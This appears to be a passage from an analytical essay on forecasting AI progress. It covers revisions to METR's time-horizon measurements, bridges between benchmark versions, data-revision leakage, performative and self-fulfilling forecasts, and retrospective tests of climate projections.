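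METR also replaced Vivaria, testing software it had written itself, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 systems in the original series. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed extensive changes to work with the new software, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. These are the results for seven of the 14:

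| System | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured from 2024.

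Over the full series from 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days. But METR had not re-tested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones for later systems. Both trend lines therefore use the same early data. Lowering GPT-4's horizon in the middle of the series and raising those of the newest systems at the end made the points fit a straight line slightly less well, but hardly changed its slope. The unchanged doubling time is therefore weak evidence that the old trend holds on the new tasks.

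According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, the main news of the update was that METR now estimated much faster progress. The old headline doubling time of seven months and the new one of 89 days use different task suites and different starting years. The starting year explains more of the gap, because the doubling time from 2024 was already 109 days on the original suite.

METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changes what it is estimating. Most of the new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but this is only limited reassurance, because those intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks and the two versions share most of their tasks.

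### Separating new tasks from new software

If METR had only compared the two published series, nobody could have told whether the tasks or the software had moved the horizons. It therefore ran some systems in both programs. Three of them have a horizon for every combination, in minutes:

| System | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
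| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With all four figures, the change in a model's horizon can be split between software and tasks in the same way as between any two elements of a forecast. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowers o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raises it by 3 on the new ones, an average of −6.5. The new tasks add 22 minutes under Vivaria and 41 under Inspect, an average of +31.5. o3's rise therefore comes from the new tasks. GPT-4o's fall is due about equally to the software and the tasks, though its horizons are so short that rounding affects the split.

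METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the changes, and that most came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 did reliably better under Vivaria, and METR suspects that its prompts and tools suited them slightly better. Two other systems were tested in both programs on the old tasks only. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimate went from 122 minutes to 164, and Opus 4.5's went from 289 to 270. Neither system's scores differed reliably between the programs, so these shifts show how large the random variation can be.

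GPT-5 had the biggest rise of the seven systems, 55%. This rise is harder to explain because METR did not run GPT-5 both ways, but the evidence from o3 suggests that the new tasks caused most of it.

### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. The tasks and the recorded results stayed the same, so this was a plain model error. The curve gives the probability p that a system completes a task that takes a human time t:

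p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR was supposed to choose the h and β that made the observed passes and failures most likely. But its code also included regularisation, which penalises large parameter values to stop a curve from fitting random noise. The penalty was proportional to β². This pushed β down and made every curve slightly too flat.

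Suppose a system solves 70% of two-hour tasks. If the curve through that point has a slope β of 0.6, it falls to 50% at 8.2 hours. If β is 0.55, it falls to 50% at 9.3 hours, which raises the 50% horizon by 14% although the system does just as well on two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon drops from 49 minutes to 45.

The penalty affected recent systems most because they solve nearly every task in the suite. Almost all the tasks are shorter than these systems' 50% horizons, so there are too few longer tasks to constrain the fitted curve beyond that point. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For weak systems, the penalty tended to make the horizon too short, so it made progress look slightly faster than it was.

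METR would record the correction as a fix to its model, while a forecaster who used METR's time horizons would record it as a fix to her input data. She would still have reason to ask how many other mistakes the data contained.

### Other ways to fit the same results

METR asked the same question and fitted a range of other curves to the same results. These curves lowered recent systems' estimated 50% horizons by up to 35% and in some cases doubled their 80% horizons. Several predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the existing curve, so choosing between them is a matter of judgement. The most accurate curve gave every system the same slope. The original penalty had pulled each system's slope towards zero, and pulling it towards the average would have worked better.

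Results can become odd near the top of the suite, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the curve shallow, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon fell to about 7 hours, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them.

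The human times are uncertain too. METR calculates that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because extreme values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR puts little weight on the exact figure.

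METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. By May, METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

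Doubling times are more reliable than individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people who failed the tasks. Counting the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, but every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task takes twice as long as recorded, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

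The slope changes if the errors depend on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for harder tasks, which would distort the trend. A METR researcher has similarly worried that, because the times for long tasks are mostly estimated, a consistent error in them could have misled METR about how much progress accelerated in 2025. Even a slight bend in the trend matters to a forecaster whose model allows for superexponential growth. According to METR, changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings become easier can move the AI Futures Project model's forecast for Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

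The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models crossed most of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so part of the fast growth in those years may have come from the uneven scale. If so, forecasters who extrapolate that growth will expect AI to complete longer tasks sooner than it does.

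### Bridges between old and new scales

A forecaster who has old scores for some systems and new scores for others needs a way to convert between them. The usual way is a bridge, a set of systems measured on both versions of the test. She fits a line through their scores:

g(new) = α + β · g(old) + ε

The function g puts the scores on a suitable scale, such as a logarithm for time horizons. The constant α shifts every system by the same amount, and ε is the scatter around the line. The slope β, which is unrelated to the steepness of METR's success curve, determines how trends change. If β is 1 on a logarithmic scale, every horizon changes by the same percentage and the doubling time stays the same. If β is above 1, the new scale stretches differences between systems, and progress looks faster.

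*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) fitted this line to seven systems with horizons in both versions. The slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling in version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings in version 1.1. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found by refitting the trend. When Costa left out each system in turn, the slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275, so the result does not depend on any single system.

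The seven systems in the table of January's results give a somewhat steeper slope, about 1.26. Converting old horizons with the line through them leaves a horizon of about an hour unchanged, shortens anything below that and lengthens anything above. Claude Sonnet 4.5's old horizon of 122 minutes would become about 148, but the 95% range for that conversion is roughly 70 minutes to 5 hours, too wide to be of much use for a single system.

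The two slopes may differ because Costa collected his version 1.1 figures in August 2026, after METR's March correction had lowered the horizons of strong systems. If his version 1.0 figures do not include that correction, his bridge combines the effects of the new tasks and the correction.

Seven systems is also a very small sample. Costa calculates that a bridge of this size has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 31 systems measured on both versions, assuming the same scatter and the same spread of scores. A 10% error in the slope matters because it makes a doubling time of 130 days look like 118 or 143 days. Evaluators could use fewer systems if they chose ones that cover the whole range of old scores, since widely spaced points give a more precise estimate of the slope.

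When a test has a maximum score, the choice of g can decide the answer. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.312 on raw percentages but 0.976 on the logit scale, which spreads out scores close to 0% and 100%. An analyst using percentages would conclude that MMLU-Pro stretches the differences between systems, while one using logits would see almost no stretch. Detecting a 10% difference here would take 23 systems, far more than the six compared. The two exams also contain different questions, so no conversion makes them measure the same thing.

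Costa's study is a single-author preprint, and he chose its 62 systems rather than sampling them from all releases. He also treated the old horizons as exact, which usually makes a slope look flatter than it is. His result for METR's two versions agrees with METR's own figures, so the direction of the change is fairly secure, but its size is much less certain.

Of the 71 quantitative results he collected for his audit, 52 came from one instrument, Time Horizon 1.1. When METR revises its suite, forecasters who seem to be working separately may all move their dates in the same month, and a reader could mistake this for several independent pieces of evidence.

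On 20 November 2026, METR again changed how it measures AI progress, publishing new results for public systems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the old ones, and others that require judgement. In one judgement task, AI systems had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Some capabilities, however, kept improving exponentially.

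Connecting such results to the old scale is harder than connecting versions 1.0 and 1.1, which both consist of tasks a computer can mark. One line cannot convert every system's score if some systems are much better at coding than at judgement and others are not. Pooling the two kinds of task would also lower systems' measured horizons even though the systems had not changed. A forecaster of automated research may still want to use the judgement tasks because they are closer to what she is trying to predict, but she should then say that her new date is based on a different quantity.

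### Data vintages

A vintage is the version of a dataset as it stood on a given date. Opus 4.5's time horizon has at least two vintages, 289 and 320 minutes, and METR's tracker keeps both series side by side with a dated list of changes. Vintages matter most when someone tests a forecasting method on past events. Later data usually contain corrections that forecasters didn't have at the time. Using those corrections in the test, which statisticians call information leakage, will make the method look better than it would have been.

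*Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) measured the effect in a COVID-19 study published in *Nature*. In that study, Aygün and colleagues reported that ERA, an AI system that writes scientific software, produced better forecasts of hospital admissions than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They tested ERA on the 2024/25 season, forecasting up to three weeks ahead for 52 states and territories. Its average error was 11% lower than the CDC's, at 25.9 against 29.1 on a standard score for probability forecasts.

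Hospitals often report late or reclassify cases, so the newest figures can change a great deal in the following weeks. The CDC's forecasters had used the figures available each week. ERA's forecasts, made after the season was over, used the settled ones. Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how much the latest available figure later changed:

| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's error ÷ CDC's error |
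|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the data barely changed, but its error was 31% lower where they changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total gain. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of the gain to leakage. That claim is slightly stronger than this table supports, since ERA still had an 8% advantage where revisions were only 1–5%. When they sorted revisions by number of admissions instead of percentage, the advantage was only 2% across all forecasts whose latest figure changed by ten or fewer.

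The leak made the test unreliable, but the method could still have been good. The following season, a revised version of the system made forecasts in real time, before anyone had the corrected figures, and came first for all three diseases in the competition. Bracher and Funk recommend real-time tests wherever possible. For tests on past data, they say researchers must reconstruct the figures as they stood on each forecasting date.

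AI forecasters can make the same mistake with time horizons. Suppose someone wants to know how well a simple exponential trend would have predicted the time horizon of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. She draws a line from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and extends it by nine months. With version 1.0, the only one that existed in early 2025, the line reaches about 140 minutes, just under half of the 289 minutes METR originally measured. With version 1.1, it reaches about 180 minutes, or 57% of the revised 320. The method looks better on the revised data because METR later lowered GPT-4's horizon, which made the line steeper. For a fair test, she should use version 1.0 for both the forecast and the outcome, or use a bridge to convert the outcome to the forecast's scale.

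## When a forecast or a policy changes the outcome

A forecaster can have a stable measuring instrument and data from the right date and still miss because someone acted on the thing she was predicting. Suppose an epidemiologist forecasts 10,000 hospital admissions this winter if the government does nothing. The government then closes schools, and hospitals admit 4,000 people. Her forecast assumed no government action, so the gap of 6,000 doesn't show whether the forecast was any good.

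Statisticians handle such cases with potential outcomes, the results that would follow from each possible action. Write Y(0) for the outcome without an intervention, Y(a) for the outcome with it and F for the forecast of Y(0). Anyone who compares F with what happened gets

Y(a) − F = [Y(a) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − F]

The difference Y(a) − Y(0) is the effect of the intervention. The difference Y(0) − F is the forecast's own error, which is negative here if the forecast was too high. Nobody ever observes Y(0), and it appears in both brackets, so the total doesn't determine either part:

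| Admissions without closures, Y(0) | Effect of closures | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | −7,000 | +1,000 |
| 9,000 | −5,000 | −1,000 |
| 5,000 | −1,000 | −5,000 |

Every row fits the known figures equally well. The epidemiologist will probably prefer a row near the top, and opponents of school closures will probably prefer the bottom one. Choosing between the rows requires other evidence, such as data from regions that kept their schools open or a rerun of the model with the closures included.

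The split makes sense only for a forecast of Y(0). If she had instead predicted actual hospital admissions, including the effects of any government action, she would have had to anticipate the closures, and the whole 6,000 would count as her error.

### Interventions that would have come anyway

The government might have closed schools without seeing the forecast, in which case the closures changed the outcome but the forecast did not. The effect of publishing a forecast is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the forecaster had not published it, rather than what would have happened if nobody had intervened.

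Suppose hospitals admitted 4,000 people after the government closed schools, and would have admitted 9,000 without the closures. Without the forecast, the government would have closed schools two weeks later, and hospitals would have admitted 6,000. The closures prevented 5,000 admissions, but the forecast prevented only 2,000, by bringing the closures forward.

It is often hard to tell whether a forecast prompted a policy or the policy was coming anyway. Dates and minutes of meetings help, but a minister may cite a forecast to justify a decision he had already made. The difference matters when judging a forecast of what will actually happen. If the closures were coming anyway, the epidemiologist missed an input she could have found in political news. If her forecast prompted them, she would have had to predict how the government would respond to her own number, and a different number would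 have produced a different response.

The AI Futures Project switched to a no-slowdown condition in August 2026, so it no longer has to predict how governments will respond to AI forecasts, including its own. But a forecast of early automation could still change the outcome by attracting investment and bringing the date forward.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton named this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that starts out false but leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He thought this happened only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit. He also warned that the prophet will point to the failed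 bank as proof of having been right all along.

In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. It fails to come true because it changes how people behave.

Merton wrote mainly about racial prejudice, and one of his examples shows how to test such a claim. White trade unionists regarded Black workers as strikebreakers and so excluded them from their unions. This shut Black workers out of so many jobs that many took work from employers facing strikes. Merton argued that the exclusion caused the strikebreaking, and pointed out that the strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions had begun to admit Black workers. He could compare industries, but someone who forecasts a single worldwide outcome has no second case to compare it with.

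Forecasts that change behaviour also make it harder to test the theories behind them. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) notes that events can confirm a false theory if its predictions are self-fulfilling, and contradict a correct one if its predictions are self-defeating. It links self-defeating predictions to "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they think will be busy. It links self-fulfilling predictions to "trackers", who do the same as others, like the bank's depositors. AI companies that speed up because they expect their rivals to speed up are behaving like trackers, and a widely believed forecast of a race could help to start one.

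### When a public forecast can still come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast could make it false. Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, answered him in 1954. They asked whether some forecast would still come true given the effect of publishing it.

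If P is the published forecast and p is the result, then p = R(P) for some function R, and a correct public forecast is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but her supporters become complacent when she is forecast to win, so she loses half a point for each point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she gets only 55%, whereas a published forecast of 56.7% would be correct.

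Such a number exists whenever R is continuous and the result must lie within fixed limits. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both from 0% to 100%, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve for R starts on or above the diagonal at 0% and ends on or below it at 100%, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. For models with many variables, the 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to more dimensions.

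Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is the ordinary one of making a correct private forecast. This seems too optimistic, because a forecaster can't find P* without knowing R. Palacio-Vera points out that R depends partly on how far people will believe the forecaster. If the candidate's supporters respond only half as strongly to the poll, the correct forecast is 58% instead of 56.7%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the analysis to markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

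Continuity is also a strong assumption when governments act at thresholds. Suppose a law takes effect if the forecast risk of a serious accident is 10% or more, and reduces the risk from 20% to 2%. Publishing any forecast of 10% or more then makes the true risk 2%, while publishing a lower one leaves it at 20%, so no published number can be correct.

A forecaster can get around this problem over many rounds by choosing her forecasts at random. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that she can always find forecasts that are right on average, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. The method runs an algorithm that would stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, then picks at random among the rules the algorithm used in past rounds. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square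 root of the number of rounds.

In the accident example, she could publish a number just above 10% five times in nine and one just below it the rest of the time. The average risk would be 10%, as she forecast, so her forecasts would be calibrated. But they would be almost useless, because the risk in any given round would be either 2% or 20%. Perdomo proves more generally that calibrated forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. An AI forecaster who predicts a single arrival date also doesn't have many rounds to average over.

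### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper uses D(θ) for the data that results when people act on a model with settings θ. Ordinary statistics treats the data as fixed, but here the data depends on the model, so a fair test scores each model on the data it produces.

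Analysts often respond to changing data by retraining, which means fitting the model again to the latest figures:

θ(next) = the settings with the smallest average error on D(θ(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, which means it is the best available model for the data it helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex, and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

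A stable forecast may not be the one with the smallest error. In a simplified version of their coin example, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the chance is then exactly 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.188. If the forecaster publishes 83%, the chance of heads is only 77%, yet the expected squared error falls to 0.183, because the higher forecast makes heads more likely and the result more predictable. Ranking forecasters by accuracy alone therefore gives them a small incentive to exaggerate in this way whenever their forecasts affect the outcome.

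A stable model can also make very bad predictions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which methods that search for a stable point find the model with the largest error, when each model is scored on the data it produces.

### Refitting a model on data it has changed

Hospitals and general practitioners use risk scores to decide which patients need attention. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed what happens when analysts refit such a score after doctors have started acting on it. In their opening example, influenza risk estimates for a population without vaccines lead to widespread vaccination. Estimates made afterwards are much lower, and readers could conclude from them that people no longer need the vaccine.

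Their main example is a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. In January, analysts calculate each patient's score from the records and send it to doctors. The doctors can then change some recorded factors, such as drug doses, and some unrecorded ones, but they can't change a patient's age. At the end of the year, analysts fit a new score to the January records and the year's emergency admissions, without data on what the doctors did in between.

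The old score estimated a patient's risk when doctors had no score, while the new one estimates the risk when doctors are acting on the old score. If doctors stopped prescribing a dangerous drug to high-scoring patients, the drug will look safer than it is. When the new score replaces the old one, doctors lose the warning that had kept the risk down.

Here is an illustrative case. An untreated patient has a 0.40 risk of admission, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, so treatment removes a share of the risk equal to k times the last score. Analysts refit every year and measure the resulting risk perfectly:

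next score = 0.40 × (1 − k × last score)

| Score | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before any treatment | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After one refit | 0.16 | 0 |
| After two | 0.304 | 0.40 |
| After three | 0.218 | 0 |
| After four | 0.269 | 0.40 |
| Long run | 0.25 | alternates between 0.40 and 0 |

Each refitted score equals the risk that patients faced the year before. With k = 1.5, doctors who acted on the original score of 0.40 cut the risk to 0.16. The next year they saw a score of 0.16 and treated less, and the risk rose to 0.304. Without refitting, the risk would have stayed at 0.16. The score eventually settles at 0.25, where it matches the observed admissions and would pass an ordinary accuracy check. A manager who took 0.25 as the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk, which has been 0.40 throughout.

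With k = 2.5, the scores never settle. One year the score is 0.40 and treatment removes all the risk, so the refitted score is 0. The next year doctors, seeing a score of 0, treat no one, and the risk returns to 0.40.

The two columns differ in how strongly each score affects the next. Raising one score by 0.01 lowers the next by 0.006 when k is 1.5, so the swings die away, and by 0.01 when k is 2.5, so they continue. Liley and colleagues prove a general version. If higher scores lead to more intervention, exactly one score would stay the same after refitting. The scores approach it if the score has a weak effect on interventions and interventions have a weak effect on risk. If a small change near that score causes an equal or larger change in the next one, the scores end up alternating between two values.

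They also show that a better model can look worse. In their simulation, a crude score had an average error of 0.124. A more accurate type of model would have had an error of 0.056 if nobody had intervened. When analysts fitted it to data collected after doctors had acted on the crude score, its error was 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 might keep the worse model. Liley and colleagues therefore thought there could be a serious flaw in a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to allow updates to medical software provided that developers monitored its performance.

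Repeatedly refitting a score until it stops changing doesn't always lead to the best use of treatment either. In one of their examples, doctors guided by the stable score left 42.8% of patients with the bad outcome, while another score left slightly fewer, 42.3%, for the same total cost.

The theorem assumes an idealised process in which new patients arrive each year, the effects of earlier treatment have worn off, and doctors always respond to a given score in the same way. Real doctors also use their own judgement and remember last year's scores, so they would probably not stop treating everyone because of one low score. Refitting is harmless if doctors use a score only to tell patients their prognosis, not to choose treatment.

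Analysts can reduce the swings by updating more slowly. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a form of retraining that penalises large jumps between rounds. If analysts in the k = 2.5 case moved the score only halfway to the refitted value, it would go from 0.40 to 0.20 and stay there. The score would stop alternating, but the more serious problem would remain because 0.20 is still half the untreated risk.

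### Remedies when there is only one world

Liley and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what a patient's risk would be without treatment. Analysts can withhold the score for some patients, control exactly how doctors respond to it, or include the effects of treatment in the model. All three depend to some extent on having many patients, but AI forecasters can observe only one course of AI development.

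The simplest approach is a hold-out group, a random sample of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. In the example above, about 40% of these patients would need emergency admission every year, whatever happened to everyone else. With 500 such patients, analysts could estimate the risk to within about 4 percentage points. The held-out patients lose any benefit from the score, which may be hard to justify if doctors already know that it helps.

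Researchers cannot observe what would have happened if AI companies had ignored forecasts and governments had passed no laws. Comparing countries is a poor substitute, since AI models, chips and researchers cross borders, and a law in one country may change what companies do in another. Controlled comparisons are possible for smaller questions, as in METR's randomised trial of coding tools, though such trials have become harder to run as developers have grown more reluctant to work without AI. An evaluator can also test the same AI system with and without a safeguard. This measures the safeguard's effect in the test, but not how users, attackers and rival companies would respond to it.

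Controlling interventions means giving doctors an exact rule, such as stopping a particular drug whenever the score is above 50%. Analysts then know what changed for each patient and can relate the year's admissions to the patient's condition after the change. AI companies and governments can do something similar by announcing in advance what they will do at each threshold. Forecasters would then know when an intervention happened and what it was.

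They would still struggle to measure its effect. The method assumes that the link between a patient's condition and the risk changes little from year to year. AI systems change a great deal in a year, and one company's pause may coincide with a new chip, a rival's release and a change in spending. Companies could get better evidence on small measures by introducing a safeguard for randomly chosen customers first, but they can't randomize the overall pace of AI progress.

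The remaining option is to model the intervention, which forecasters can always attempt. In the hospital example with k = 1.5, treatment removes 60% of the risk in the year after the original score. Analysts who know this can divide the observed 0.16 by 0.40, the share of risk that remains, to recover the untreated risk of 0.40. If they assume treatment removes only 50%, they get 0.32, and if they assume 80%, they get 0.80. The estimate of untreated risk is only as accurate as the assumption about how well treatment worked, and the admissions figures alone can't show which assumption is right.

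When analysts can examine patients again after treatment, Liley and colleagues prefer modelling to hold-outs, because the second examination shows what the treatment changed. They warn that old models can lose accuracy because of interventions or gradual change in the world, and that distinguishing the two usually requires frequent observation. AI forecasters can apply this by measuring the steps between a policy and its expected effect. For instance, a cap on computing power should first reduce the amount companies use for training. If progress slows but that amount keeps growing as before, the cap is unlikely to be the reason.

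Forecasters can also publish a separate forecast for each possible action before anyone knows which one will be taken. Suppose the epidemiologist had predicted 10,000 admissions without school closures and 4,500 with them. The 4,000 admissions would then directly test the lower forecast, which was fairly accurate. They would also give the higher one some support, since both came from the same model. But if she had overestimated both how fast the disease spreads and how much closures help, the two errors could have cancelled out in the lower forecast and left the higher one far too high.

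## Re-running old forecasts with the inputs that occurred

A forecaster who has kept her model can test it afterwards by running it again with the inputs and the policy that actually occurred. Write M for the model, x and a for the inputs and policy she assumed, x′ and a′ for the ones that occurred, and Y for the outcome. Then

Y − M(x, a) = [Y − M(x′, a′)] + [M(x′, a′) − M(x, a′)] + [M(x, a′) − M(x, a)]

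The brackets are, in order, the model error, the input error and the effect of the intervention as the model calculates it.

Take the epidemiologist who forecast 10,000 hospital admissions without school closures and 4,500 with them. The government closed schools, and hospitals admitted 4,000 people. Suppose more people also got vaccinated than she had assumed, and her model gives 3,600 admissions when she re-runs it with the closures and the actual vaccination rate.

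| Part of the error | Calculation | Admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | 4,000 − 3,600 | +400 |
| Input error | 3,600 − 4,500 | −900 |
| Modelled effect of the closures | 4,500 − 10,000 | −5,500 |
| Total | 4,000 − 10,000 | −6,000 |

Her published forecast was 6,000 too high, but with the right inputs her model's forecast was only 400 too low. Any such split depends on the order in which the inputs are corrected, so the second and third rows would change if she corrected the vaccination rate before the policy. The model error would still be +400.

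She can calculate every row without knowing what would have happened if schools had stayed open, which nobody can observe. But the third row describes closures in her model, and real closures may work differently. If the model is wrong about how a policy works, that error is counted in the first row with the model's other errors.

Suppose closures cut admissions by 55% in her model but by only 40% in reality. Without closures, hospitals would then have admitted about 6,700 people, whereas her model gives 8,000 with the true vaccination rate. Yet the first row shows an error of only 400. A small model error is therefore weaker evidence for a model when a large intervention took place.

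### Climate projections since 1970

Climate scientists can test projections that are more than fifty years old. To project warming, a modeller must assume how greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate will change. Scientists measure the combined effect of these influences on the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre and call it forcing.

For *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched for early papers that gave both projected temperatures and the assumptions behind them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added one from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They compared all 17 with five temperature records, starting when each projection was published and ending in 2017, or when the projection ended if that was sooner.

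They did not rerun the models. Instead, they compared the amount of warming per unit of forcing in each projection with the amount in the real world:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If warming is proportional to forcing, this shortcut can replace a rerun. For example, a model that gave 1°C of warming for 2 watts per square metre would give 0.5°C for 1 watt per square metre.

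Before the correction, 10 of the 17 projections matched the observed warming, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. After it, 14 did. Five more projections matched, but one published by Mitchell in 1970 no longer did. That projection overestimated the warming per unit of forcing and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and its temperatures had looked right because these two errors offset each other.

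The rise from 10 to 14 makes the improvement look bigger than it was. The actual forcing is uncertain, which widens the confidence intervals and makes it easier for a projection to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The correction did help the projections whose inputs were furthest off. For example, the first IPCC report's score rose from 0.63 to 0.86.

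The shortcut also fails when forcing changes abruptly. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, reports that the shortcut made little difference for projections with steadily rising forcing but worked badly for one in which forcing levelled off after 2000. Oceans take decades to warm, so temperatures keep rising after forcing levels off, and the ratio of warming to forcing becomes misleading, which a full rerun would avoid.

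The analyst also has to decide which steps count as inputs and which as part of the model. McKitrick (2020), a critic of climate projections, describes how modellers take emissions forecasts from outside, convert them into concentrations of gases in the air, and convert those into forcing. An analyst who substitutes the actual forcing corrects the emissions forecast, but also removes any errors in the two conversions. Those errors would then count as input errors, although they came from the modellers' own equations.

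### Hansen's 1988 projection

The best-known of the 17 projections come from a 1988 paper by the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues, which was cited in testimony to the US Congress that year. They published three scenarios and called the middle one, Scenario B, "perhaps the most plausible". Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred, and critics have often cited it as a failure.

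According to Hausfather and colleagues, forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than it did in reality. The scenario's warming was 54% too high. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so with the actual forcing the model would have produced roughly 21% too much warming. Wrong inputs account for about 33 of the 54 percentage points, and the model accounts for the other 21.

Some of the 21-point excess may come from how scientists measure temperature. The models give air temperatures everywhere, but the observed records use water temperatures over the oceans, and those have risen more slowly. Measuring the models' output in the same way would lower their warming by about 7% and reduce the excess to around 13%. Even an excess of 21% is within the margin of uncertainty.

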